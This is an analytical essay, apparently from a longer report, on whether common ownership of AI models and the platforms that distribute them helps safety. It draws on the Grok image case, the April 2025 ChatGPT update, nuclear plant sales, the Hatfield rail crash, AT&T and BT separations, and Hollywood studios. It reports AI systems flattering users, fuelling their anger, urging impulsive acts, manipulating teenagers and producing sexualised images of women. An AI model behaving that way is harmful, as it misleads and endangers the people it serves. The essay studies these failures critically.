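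Common ownership isn't necessary for AI products to cause harm either. Character.AI, a chatbot start-up without a social network, faced lawsuits over sexual and manipulative conversations with teenagers, although Apple and Google had to approve its app for their stores. Nudify apps also got into both stores.

Thin staffing explains much of the Grok case but little of Meta's, because Meta had many reviewers, and they approved the policy. The owner's preferences explain both cases better. Musk personally promoted the image function and reportedly reacted to the trend with laughing emojis. *Le Monde* reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

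Ownership determines how far those preferences reach. A permissive developer that depends on another company's network has to deal with an owner who has different liabilities and perhaps different preferences. A separately owned X would have faced Ofcom's fines without sharing in Grok's revenue. If it had suspended Grok's account on 5 January, when Ofcom first made contact, instead of limiting it three days later, it might have prevented about 600,000 sexualised images of women, based on the average daily rate. X was able to suspend the account and had briefly done so in August 2025, which Musk called an error.

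But a separate owner might have welcomed the record traffic too. Ownership probably affected the number of images and how long they kept appearing, and had much less effect on whether xAI would build such a function at all.

A good test would compare the same version of Grok, at the same time, on X and on a social network with another owner. Ownership would explain much of the scale if the other network blocked the function within a day or two of the first complaints, but little if it took as long as X did. To isolate the effect of staffing, researchers could compare one integrated company's record before and after it enlarged its safety team. A change of chief executive at such a company would provide some evidence about the effect of preferences.

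No other social network carried Grok in this way, but X's own records allow a close comparison, because other accounts on X also post and advertise fake nudes under the same rules and the same owner. If X removed those posts and ads more quickly than it restrained Grok, that would be strong evidence that it favoured its own product. The little public evidence points the other way. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it. This suggests that X moderates everyone laxly, which selling Grok to another company would not have fixed.

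The Commission can demand the records that would settle this, but its order to preserve the Grok files lasts only until the end of 2026.

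## Safety advantages of single ownership

A company that owns both an AI model and the platform that distributes it can monitor how people use the model, withdraw a bad version from all its users at once, and pass warnings between teams internally. It also can't blame a supplier when something goes wrong. Single ownership doesn't guarantee a quick response, however. X took about two weeks to stop Grok from undressing people in images, although one company owned everything that had to change. A supporter of integration can reply that a more careful owner could have done it in a day, and that two separate companies might have taken longer than X did because they disagreed over who was responsible.

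### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and then making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the one that had limited flattery.

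| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began sending the update to ChatGPT users |
| Friday 25 April | Finished sending it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its explanation |

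Users got some relief after three days and got the old model back after about five. OpenAI did not need another company's consent to make these changes, and it could read the feedback in its own app instead of waiting for a customer to report a fault. Two years earlier, it had warned Microsoft about the Bing chatbot but could not stop Microsoft from launching it.

But OpenAI's close view of its users also contributed to the mistake. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had discussed sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It launched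 the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The lack of a company boundary helped the testers' doubts reach the decision-makers, but it did not make anyone act on those doubts. A reviewer with the right to refuse could have used them to force a delay.

A separately owned platform would probably have approved the update. It would also have wanted satisfied users, and it might not have known there was anything to review, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. To catch the fault, a platform would have needed notice of every change to the model and staff who spent time talking to each new version.

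OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce small changes. These measures are sensible, but no platform has a contractual right to enforce them.

### Speed and reach

The GPT‑4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company that can withdraw a model from all its users at once can release one just as widely, so the number of people exposed to a fault matters as much as how long it lasts.

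Suppose a company releases a faulty model to 500 million daily users and withdraws it after four days, for a total of 2 billion user-days of exposure. Now suppose five separate platforms have 100 million daily users each and adopt new models a week apart. If the fault becomes public within a few days, the other four can refuse the model. Even if the first takes ten days to withdraw it, the exposure is only 1 billion user-days. These figures are invented. A single owner can get the same benefit by releasing a model to a few users first. OpenAI did this, but it mainly checked whether those users liked the model.

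The power to withdraw a model depends more on who runs it than on who owns the platform. A developer that serves a thousand companies from its own machines can restore an older version for all of them. Google can't do that for Siri, because Apple runs the Gemini-based models itself. Common ownership therefore makes withdrawal faster mainly when a different company would otherwise host the model.

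### Effort to adapt the model

A merged company has more reason to adapt its model to the product than a separate platform that pays a licence fee, but it can't switch to a rival's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* works out over two periods when the gain outweighs the loss. One developer supplies a model in the first period, and a rival offers an alternative in the second. The deployer, which builds the product, earns θ for each unit of use, pays the developer a fee w, and chooses how much effort to put into adaptation. In the first period, the most profitable effort is:

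(1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Here c is the cost of adaptation, and η is openness, or how much the developer discloses that makes adaptation easier. If one company owns both businesses, w falls to zero. The owner also chooses the greatest openness, since it no longer has to worry that disclosure will help the deployer move to a rival. Both changes raise effort.

Greater use of the product in the first period also makes it cheaper to keep adapting the same model in the second, and k measures the strength of this effect in the paper's model. A separate deployer can give up the experience gained with the first model and switch to the rival's, which is cheaper to adapt if the first developer disclosed a lot.

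The paper's illustrations use θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With these values and k = 0.1, the merged company's effort in the first period is 6.3, compared with 3.1 for a separate deployer. In the second period it is 10.2, compared with 14.1 for a deployer that has switched.

Integration is therefore better only when k is above a threshold, which depends on whose interests count. In the same example, the threshold is about 0.12 for the combined profit of developer and deployer, 0.17 for users, and 0.18 for everyone together, including the rival developer. At 0.17, first-period experience roughly halves the merged company's later costs. Between 0.12 and 0.17, the two companies gain from merging but their users lose, so a profitable merger is not necessarily good for the public.

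These results assume that the rival models are equally capable and that the merged company uses only its own model. If the company can use the rival's model for some of its work, as Microsoft does in Copilot, any loss from integration is smaller.

Learning how a model fails in a particular product is probably a case of strong k, which favours integration, because much of that knowledge is useless with another model. However, the paper treats quality as whatever makes people use the product more. Training ChatGPT on users' ratings was meant to improve quality in roughly that sense, and it made the model worse for them, so more effort improves safety only if the company directs it at safety.

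### Nuclear plants after their sale

If single ownership makes complex systems safer, splitting up integrated companies should make those systems more dangerous. American nuclear power is one test of this. Most reactors once belonged to utilities that also delivered electricity to homes at regulated prices. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers that charged market prices for power.

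Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. This difference-in-differences method removes nationwide trends and lasting differences between plants. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses among workers. The estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare. The sales also raised generation by ten percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

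Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns a lot once it is built, so an owner paid at market prices loses a lot of money when a fault forces a shutdown, more than a utility whose regulated prices covered its costs.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed the improvement. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies, they found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns, which were no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. It is safer to conclude that the sales did not clearly harm safety than that they clearly improved it.

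Even that is weak evidence about vertical separation alone, because prices and owners changed at the same time. Davis and Wolfram point out in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most companies had owned only one or two reactors, while the three largest came to control more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can apply a lesson from one to all the others, so some of the gain may have come from putting more plants under one owner.

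Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. Owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs. The probability of a catastrophe also cannot be measured directly from the data. These warnings matter for AI because most countries have no AI regulator with comparable powers of inspection. The financial incentive for safety is also weaker in AI, since a dangerous reactor stops earning when it shuts down, but a chatbot that misbehaves can attract more users.

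### The Hatfield rail crash

Britain's railways offer a better test of how splitting up an organisation affects information and responsibility. British Rail ran both the track and the trains until April 1994, when the government began dividing it into about 100 organisations and privatising them. Railtrack owned the track, other companies ran the trains, and contractors maintained the rails.

On 17 October 2000, an express train derailed near Hatfield at 185 kilometres an hour, killing four people and injuring more than 70. A rail full of fatigue cracks had broken into pieces under it. According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the railway had already identified the rail as in poor condition. Someone should have replaced it or slowed the trains.

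The official investigation's 2006 report blamed the contractor, Balfour Beatty, for managing inspection and maintenance badly, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. An essay from the Evatt Foundation quotes the head of the company that ran the train, who blamed incompetent management "somewhere between Railtrack and the contractor." Railway Gazette reported that Railtrack accepted responsibility at once and said it had planned to replace the rail that November.

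Kemp, in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, thinks the investigation paid too little attention to how the government had divided the rail industry. The kind of rail cracking that caused the crash depends on the shape of the wheels, the suspension, the weight of the train and the state of the track, so no single company controlled it. Under British Rail, the chairman was ultimately accountable for safety, and every department could consult the same research centre, which had studied such cracks in the 1970s. After the split, nobody was responsible for the whole system, and commercial contracts made it harder for engineers to meet and work out a compromise. Railtrack had passed much of its engineering knowledge to contractors, and one of its quality managers told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety."

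Kemp makes a good argument for single ownership, because AI products can also fail through interactions between their parts. The sycophantic update combined several changes that had seemed fine separately, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Memory is a feature of the app, so a developer that supplied only the model could easily have missed its effect.

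But British Rail had not solved the problem either. Kemp notes that it never asked train designers to guard against this cracking, and Railway Gazette reported that rail breaks had been increasing since 1989, five years before the split. Kemp also points to aviation, where separate companies run aircraft and airports with an excellent safety record, and concludes that separation is not dangerous in itself.

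Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, used records from 1967 to 2003 to estimate how many accidents there would have been if British Rail's steady improvement up to 1993 had continued. The privatised railway had fewer accidents than estimated in every class. Deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than expected, but only because of one very severe crash, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. The comparison assumes that British Rail would have kept improving at the same rate, which nobody can check.

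Evans also wrote the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which lists weaker communication of safety information between companies among the risks of restructuring. It found few studies, none of which showed that restructuring had made railways less safe. Of the three countries with suitable records, only Britain had separated track from trains. The American studies cover deregulation and the Japanese one covers privatisation. Countries also generally spent much more on safety regulation while they restructured. The evidence suggests that a well-regulated industry can separate track from trains without a rise in accidents, but it does not show that separation by itself is harmless.

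### What a contract could supply

Railtrack could put many of the Hatfield board's recommendations into its contracts. The board wanted Railtrack to remove any "perverse incentive" to neglect the track, to have access to defect data and keep that data when it changed contractors, and to send out urgent safety information without lengthy contract amendments. It also wanted clear rules on who must impose a speed limit on damaged track. A model developer and a platform could agree on similar terms.

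| Advantage of single ownership | Contract term that could replace it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use the model | The platform reports complaints, misuse and changes in behaviour | The platform may hide embarrassing facts, and privacy limits what it can share |
| Fast withdrawal | Either company may suspend the model at once and settle the costs later | Each must trust the other not to use this right for commercial reasons |
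| More effort to adapt the model | A fixed yearly fee instead of a charge for each use | The developer no longer earns more when people use the product more |
| No supplier to blame | The two companies agree how to share the cost of harm | Victims are not parties to the contract |
| Shared knowledge | Joint testing, and notice of every change to the model | Much practical knowledge is hard to write down |

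The fixed fee matters most for the welfare model. A deployer that pays nothing extra for each use has the same incentive to make an effort in the first period as an equally open merged company, and it can still switch to a better model later.

Making the two companies responsible to the public takes a law as well as a contract. The law could impose joint and several liability, which would let a victim claim the full cost of the harm from either company and leave the two to divide it between themselves. The victim would not have to prove which company caused the harm, and neither company could avoid liability by blaming the other.

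Contracts also work only if someone is willing to enforce them. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's clearance, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft too much to make it stop. A company that owns both the model and the platform can order such a test to stop. It can also act in situations that no contract covers, and it can change the training, the standing instructions and the app together, as the sycophancy problem required.

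Only common ownership reliably gives one company authority over the whole product. But the same authority allowed OpenAI to release the update despite its testers' doubts. If OpenAI had been obliged to share those doubts, a separately owned platform with a contractual right to hold back updates for a week could have acted on them.

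## Telephone networks: splitting the Bell System and British Telecom

For most of the twentieth century, the American telephone company AT&T argued that the network was safe only if one company controlled everything attached to it. Its group of companies, the Bell System, provided local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones, ran the long-distance lines, and made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach any device that the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T cut off customers who broke the rule. As the platform's owner, AT&T therefore decided whether its rivals' products were safe, and nobody outside the company tested the products AT&T made itself.

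### Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the call. In 1948 its manufacturer complained to the FCC that AT&T was telling dealers and customers that the tariff banned it. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued that the device did harm because anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and have trouble hearing it. The FCC took seven years to decide, and sided with AT&T.

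In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the FCC's decision. The FCC itself had found that the cup did no physical damage. At worst, it made the speaker's voice up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted, which only the two people on the call could hear. Cupping a hand around the mouthpiece had much the same effect, and AT&T did not object to that. The judges held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental." They also thought the procedure unfair, because AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission.

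AT&T rewrote its tariff but still barred most devices, including the Carterfone, which the Texan inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. When an operator put a telephone handset in its cradle, the Carterfone relayed voices between the telephone and a two-way radio, so a worker on an oil rig could talk to someone at home. Carter sold about 3,500 while the telephone companies threatened to disconnect the buyers.

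The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the whole ban because it "prohibits the use of harmless as well as harmful devices." AT&T had argued that if outsiders supplied some of the equipment, nobody would be responsible for the whole system, which is close to Kemp's explanation of the Hatfield rail crash. It had also argued that outside suppliers would resist network improvements that made their devices obsolete. The FCC answered that AT&T could still ban harmful devices and set reasonable standards for the rest. If AT&T later changed the standards, owners of outdated devices would have to adapt them or stop using them.

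The decision also moved the burden of proof to the telephone company. The Supreme Court of California later read it to mean that a company could not ban a device merely because it might harm the network, and had to show that the device did so or probably would.

### Protective couplers

In January 1969 AT&T lifted its ban on customers attaching their own equipment, but it required them to connect it through a protective coupler, a box that AT&T designed, installed and rented out. The FCC let the new tariff take effect without approving it, although critics complained that AT&T was again assuming that outside equipment would harm the network instead of showing it.

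The coupler for modems, the devices that let computers communicate over telephone lines, cost $2 to $4 a month. It limited the strength of their signals and left dialling under Bell's control. According to History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*, the early version could not dial or answer automatically, while Bell's own modems could do both without a coupler. The Second Circuit's *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) describes two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, needed no coupler, but the hotel that bought directly from the manufacturer had to have one. For an ordinary home telephone, the coupler cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T, so competitors could not enter that market.

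AT&T had some independent support. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel advising the FCC concluded that uncontrolled connection could harm people, property and the network's performance. Excess voltage on a line, for example, can injure a repair worker. The panel, which included two Bell officials among its fourteen members, accepted either couplers or enforced technical standards as a solution. AT&T also said it feared antitrust suits if it set up a scheme to certify its competitors' products. That fear was reasonable, but a public body could have run the scheme.

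### The evidence of harm

In a 1971 internal report, AT&T staff admitted that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm" from equipment that customers had already connected. The equipment maker Litton used the report as evidence when it sued AT&T. Another report in 1972 recommended dropping the couplers. In 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, nevertheless publicly opposed certification and warned of a "perhaps irreversible threat" to the network.

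State regulators, who feared that lost equipment revenue would push up local bills, studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded in 1973 that this equipment had made service worse. The FCC reviewed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own (History of Computer Communications, *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*). A list of failures in rival products is weak evidence against them without a comparable count for the owner's products.

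A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The appeals court upheld the award in 1983, though it had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. Judge Harold Greene also found the evidence against the couplers persuasive in the government's antitrust case, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. That evidence indicated that the couplers did not even protect against all the recognised harms. But he ruled before AT&T had finished its defence, and the two sides settled before he reached a final verdict.

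Connecting outside equipment posed a small risk to the telephone network. In 1974 the FCC assumed that a four-battery answering machine made by Phonemate could not damage the network, but the machine had a design fault that could do so in certain circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit that Phonemate built into every machine, which solved the problem without a separate box.

The couplers might explain why so few cases of harm came to light, since about 160,000 were in use by 1978. But the armed forces, television networks and many farmers had connected their own equipment for years without apparent trouble. AT&T was right that outside equipment could do harm, but it greatly overstated how much protection the network needed.

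### Registration

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme that let customers plug a telephone straight into the network once its manufacturer had shown that the model met published technical limits. The limits and procedures filled 112 pages. They covered four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing machines, and worse service for people other than those on the call. The last category follows the Hush-A-Phone ruling, and it left poor sound quality on the call itself as a matter for the buyer.

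Registration also applied to AT&T's own telephones, though the FCC accepted nearly all existing types automatically. A dissenting judge in the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) saw no safety reason to include them, because telephone companies had been connecting their own equipment for about a hundred years. According to the government's evidence in the antitrust case, AT&T first proposed strict standards to the FCC, then asked for looser ones once the standards would also apply to its own products. Greene could not use this as grounds for liability, since companies have a right to lobby regulators, but it suggests that AT&T did not believe the strict standards were necessary.

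The Bell System estimated that the programme would cost $94 million in its first year. An association of state regulators expected consumers to lose between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980, mainly because telephone companies would earn less from equipment and charge more for local calls. The court's majority thought the FCC had considered the costs adequately, and upheld the programme. In 1978, ten years after the Carterfone decision, the FCC dropped the last special protective requirements for business switchboards.

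The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) credits registration with a competitive market, falling prices and many new kinds of equipment. It also describes two weaknesses. The FCC took most of its limits from telephone companies' internal standards, because those companies had almost all the expertise in the 1970s. Formal rule changes were too slow for new technology, so the FCC had to keep granting exceptions. Under the rules in the Federal Register's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), a private council took over publishing the standards, which accredited industry bodies write. Paperwork the FCC filed in 2026 shows the system still operates.

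Registration never covered the network's own equipment. In January 1990, a fault in AT&T's own software update blocked about half the calls on its long-distance network for nine hours, a failure on a scale that no customer's telephone had ever caused.

### Subsidiaries and conduct rules

Registration settled who could connect a device, but regulators also worried about a monopoly that sold other products over its own network. AT&T could use its telephone profits to subsidise those products or give rivals worse connections. Regulators in the United States and Britain tried separating the network from these other businesses to different degrees.

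| Arrangement | What it separated | Who enforced it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Computer Inquiry | Staff, accounts and equipment, under the same owner | FCC | 1980–1986 |
| Third Computer Inquiry | Nothing; it set rules on conduct | FCC | From 1986, with interruptions by the courts |
| Consent decree | Ownership of local lines and of long-distance service | A federal judge and the Justice Department | 1984–1996 |
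| Openreach as a division | Management, information and incentives | Ofcom and a board inside BT | 2005–2018 |
| Openreach as a company | Also the board and legal employer, under the same parent | Ofcom | From 2017 |

The FCC first tried what it called maximum separation in 1971, when it required telephone companies to sell data processing through subsidiaries with their own officers, staff, accounts and equipment. But many new services mixed communication with computing, and it was unclear which rules applied to them. In its Second Computer Inquiry in 1980, the FCC instead distinguished basic service, which carried a customer's message unchanged, from enhanced service, which did something more with the message, such as storing it or looking up an answer. AT&T could sell enhanced services and equipment for customers' premises only through a fully separate subsidiary, which had to buy network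 service on the same terms as its competitors.

According to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, AT&T objected that it would lose the benefits of running the businesses together, and the Justice Department doubted that the FCC had the power to dictate a company's structure. AT&T soon lost one such benefit. In 1981 the FCC refused to let it offer voicemail from inside its telephone exchanges, where the service would have been cheap to provide.

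By 1986 the FCC had decided that the loss of such services outweighed the protection that separation gave. Its Third Computer Inquiry let telephone companies run both businesses together if they gave rivals connections as good as their own, published planned changes to the network and kept separate accounts. A federal appeals court rejected much of this in 1990 and part of the revised version in 1994, because the FCC had not properly explained why conduct rules would prevent discrimination. Meanwhile, the companies mostly kept offering integrated services under temporary permissions. Separation is hard to reimpose once a company has merged its staff and systems.

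A separate subsidiary was no more an outside check on AT&T than an in-house safety team is on an AI company, but it forced AT&T to write down the terms on which the two businesses dealt with each other. Outsiders could then compare those terms with the terms for everyone else.

### The 1982 consent decree

The Justice Department brought a competition case against AT&T in November 1974. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, notes that the attorney general wanted to restore confidence in his department after Watergate. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* summarises the department's argument that long-distance companies had to reach their customers through local lines they could not duplicate, which gave the Bell System the chance to discriminate against them.

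The Justice Department chose to remove the incentive to discriminate instead of policing the behaviour. Under its *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), which revised a 1956 settlement, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, and they became part of seven regional companies. AT&T kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and its laboratories. The decree barred the regional companies from long-distance service, manufacturing telephone equipment and information services, because a local monopoly in those markets would have had the same reason to favour itself as the old AT&T.

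Greene supervised the decree for twelve years. A regional company could get a ban lifted by showing no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition. The companies filed hundreds of requests, some of which took years to resolve, and Greene came to decide much of the country's telephone policy. He reluctantly lifted the ban on information services in 1991, after an appeals court told him to reconsider.

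Congress ended the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, because it expected competition in local service to make the bans unnecessary. The Act let the regional companies offer long-distance service in their own areas once they had opened their local networks to rivals. These companies then began to merge. One of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

Safety came up mainly as an argument against the breakup. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case in 1981 because the armed forces depended on a single well-run network. The decree partly met this concern by requiring the local companies to keep one central point of contact for national security and emergencies, which shows that a split can preserve some coordination if the terms require it.

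The later record on reliability is mixed. The 1990 failure began when AT&T released an inadequately tested update to equipment it had made, programmed and operated itself. In the summer of 1991, millions of customers in several cities lost service after DSC Communications, an outside supplier to the regional companies, changed a few lines of signalling software without fully testing them. The FCC responded by requiring telephone companies to report large failures, which helped regardless of who owned the equipment.

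### Openreach

Britain kept the local network and the retail business under one owner. British Telecom, now BT, owned the lines to nearly every home, and rivals who rented them complained of slow, poor service. Ofcom threatened to refer the market to the Competition Commission, which could have ordered a breakup. To avoid the referral, BT made legally binding commitments in September 2005 to run the local network as a separate division, Openreach.

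Openreach had its own management, offices and brand, and its managers' bonuses depended on its own results. It had to supply BT's retail arm and outside companies with the same products, at the same prices, through the same systems. BT also had to keep Openreach's commercial information from its own retail staff. An Equality of Access Board with a majority of independent members monitored compliance and reported breaches. BT set aside about £70 million for the initial reorganisation and later had to rebuild many of the computer systems the two sides had shared.

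Rivals were running their own broadband equipment on about 200,000 of BT's lines at the end of 2005 and on more than five million three years later. Both the separation and lower wholesale prices contributed to this growth.

The separation worked less well for service quality and investment. BT still controlled Openreach's strategy and budget, and complaints about slow repairs and too little fibre continued. In March 2017, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other companies for late installations of business lines in 2013 and 2014. That kind of misconduct is easy to miss under a rule that compares BT's treatment of its own retail arm with its treatment of rivals, because a supplier can treat both equally badly.

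BT agreed the same month to make Openreach a legally separate company, after Ofcom had said it would seek to impose the change. Openreach Limited has its own board with a majority of independent directors, and about 32,000 employees moved to it in 2018. It must consult its customers on large investments and can do so without telling BT's retail arm. An Ofcom unit monitors the arrangement. But BT still owns the company and the network, and it sets the overall budget. Ofcom preferred legal separation to a full split partly because dividing BT's huge pension scheme would have been slow and expensive.

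Openreach's full-fibre network reached fewer than a million homes and businesses in 2017 and more than 20 million by late 2025. Competing builders and more favourable price rules encouraged the investment too, so it is unclear how much of it the new board caused. The arrangement has lasted because it gives rivals most of what they wanted and leaves BT's shareholders owning Openreach. Ofcom can also still threaten to go further.

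### From telephones to AI models

The most useful part of this history for AI is probably the rule that the owner's equipment had to meet the same published standard as everyone else's. A platform that refuses a rival's assistant for safety reasons should be able to show that its own model passes the same test. Outsiders could then compare how often each model fails, as the FCC did with the 1,523 cases.

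Such a standard would be much harder to write for AI. A telephone connects to the network at a socket, where engineers can measure voltage and signal strength, and a design that passes today will pass next year. An AI model's behaviour depends on what people ask it, and its developer can change it overnight, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of ChatGPT. The FCC's rules could not keep up even with modems. An AI standard would have to cover how a company tests and monitors each update, and could not rely on a single approval. It would also have to be ready sooner than telephone registration, which took seven years from the Carterfone decision.

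The burden of proof should not carry over to AI unchanged either. It made sense to ask AT&T for evidence of harm because a bad telephone usually caused a little noise on the line and someone could unplug it. Nobody should have to wait for proof that a model has helped someone build a biological weapon. For that kind of danger, it is fairer to require a good test result before release than evidence of past harm.

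The biggest difference from the AI case is that these separations were meant to create neutral carriers. Openreach has no reason to favour BT's retail customers, but it also should not refuse a broadband company because of what people do online. If an AI company had to split off or wall off its distribution business in the same way, the new platform would be unable to turn away unsafe models, as it would be under a careless neutrality rule, unless it had an explicit right to refuse models that fail a published test.

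## Film and broadcasting: separating studios, networks and outlets

A cinema or television station is a closer match for an AI platform than a telephone company is, because it chooses what to show, while a telephone company carries whatever its customers say. The best-known film case counts against separation. For about twenty years, Hollywood's biggest studios enforced strict rules on what films could contain, partly because they owned the leading cinemas. After the government made them give up the cinemas, the rules lost much of their force.

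### The Production Code and its seal

In the 1930s and 1940s, five companies (Paramount, Warner Brothers, Twentieth Century-Fox, RKO and Loew's, which owned MGM) made films, distributed them and showed them in their own cinemas. The historian Koppes estimates in *Show Stoppers* that they had about 20% of American cinemas but 50 to 80% of cinema revenue, because they owned the large city-centre venues that showed new films first.

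In 1930 the studios adopted the Production Code, a set of rules on crime, sex, religion and other subjects. At first it had little effect. A studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to executives from other studios, who usually sided with the studio because they might want the same favour later. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and a studio that followed the Code risked losing its audience to competitors whose films had more sex.

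Independent cinemas had little say over which films they showed, because the studios sold films in packages, a practice called block booking. A cinema that wanted the hits had to take the rest, including films the studio had not yet made. A boycott called by the Catholic archbishop of Philadelphia cut takings at neighbourhood cinemas by 15 to 20%, and much of the loss fell on independent owners who had never had a real chance to refuse the films. Separate ownership did little to check the studios while block booking took away the cinemas' choice.

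In 1934, under threat of wider boycotts and federal censorship, the studios' trade association set up the Production Code Administration and put Joseph Breen, a Catholic former journalist, in charge. Breen's staff vetted scripts before filming, then reviewed the finished films and gave a seal to those that passed. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York, which cared more about the industry's reputation than about any one film. A member that broke the agreement faced a $25,000 fine. In *Hollywood's Censor*, Doherty (2007) argues that cinema owners had more to fear from the studios, which would blacklist a cinema that showed uncertified films. The association estimated that 98% of the films on American screens in 1938 had a seal.

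Breen's office comes close to passing the three tests of an outside check. It saw each film early, it could keep a film out of the best cinemas, and the studios that paid for it stood to lose money if the public took offence. That funding meant it was not fully independent, but no single studio controlled it. Because the five companies owned the cinemas, they could enforce a promise that each of them had reason to break.

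The rules were often bad. Until December 1956, the code reproduced in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* (Hayes, 2009) forbade films to show sexual relationships between black and white people. Independent producers also complained that Breen was stricter with them than with the big studios, which Breen angrily denied. Whether or not they were right, the seal protected the big studios' hold on the market as well as public morals.

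Accounts differ on how tightly the seal controlled cinemas. In 1946 Howard Hughes's company sued the association, which had certified his western *The Outlaw* but rejected some of its advertisements. The company claimed that more than 90% of cinemas refused uncertified films. Judge Bright (1946), in *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*, found no proof that any cinema or distributor had turned a film away for lack of a seal, and noted that many uncertified films were showing. But *The Outlaw* still had its seal, so no cinema had yet had to decide whether to refuse it for lack of one, and Bright was ruling on a request for a temporary order before any trial. The trade newsletter Harrison's Reports (1954), written for independent cinema owners, later recalled that an uncertified film could not play in the important cinemas while the studios owned most of them. Both accounts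 can be true because thousands of small cinemas were outside the studios' control.

### The Paramount ruling and *The Moon Is Blue*

The government's case against the studios was about competition, not the Code. The Justice Department sued in 1938 over practices such as price-fixing and block booking. In 1946 a lower court banned many of these practices but would not make the studios sell their cinemas. According to Time's *Divorce Denied*, the court considered a sale too drastic and doubted that, for some years, new owners would serve the public as well. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the question back to the lower court. It held that the studios should lose cinema holdings they had gained through illegal practices, and could lose even lawfully acquired ones if they had used them to suppress competition.

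Paramount settled and agreed to split. In February 1950 the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York (1950), ordered the remaining integrated companies to separate. By early 1953 only Loew's still had its cinemas, and it finished separating in 1959.

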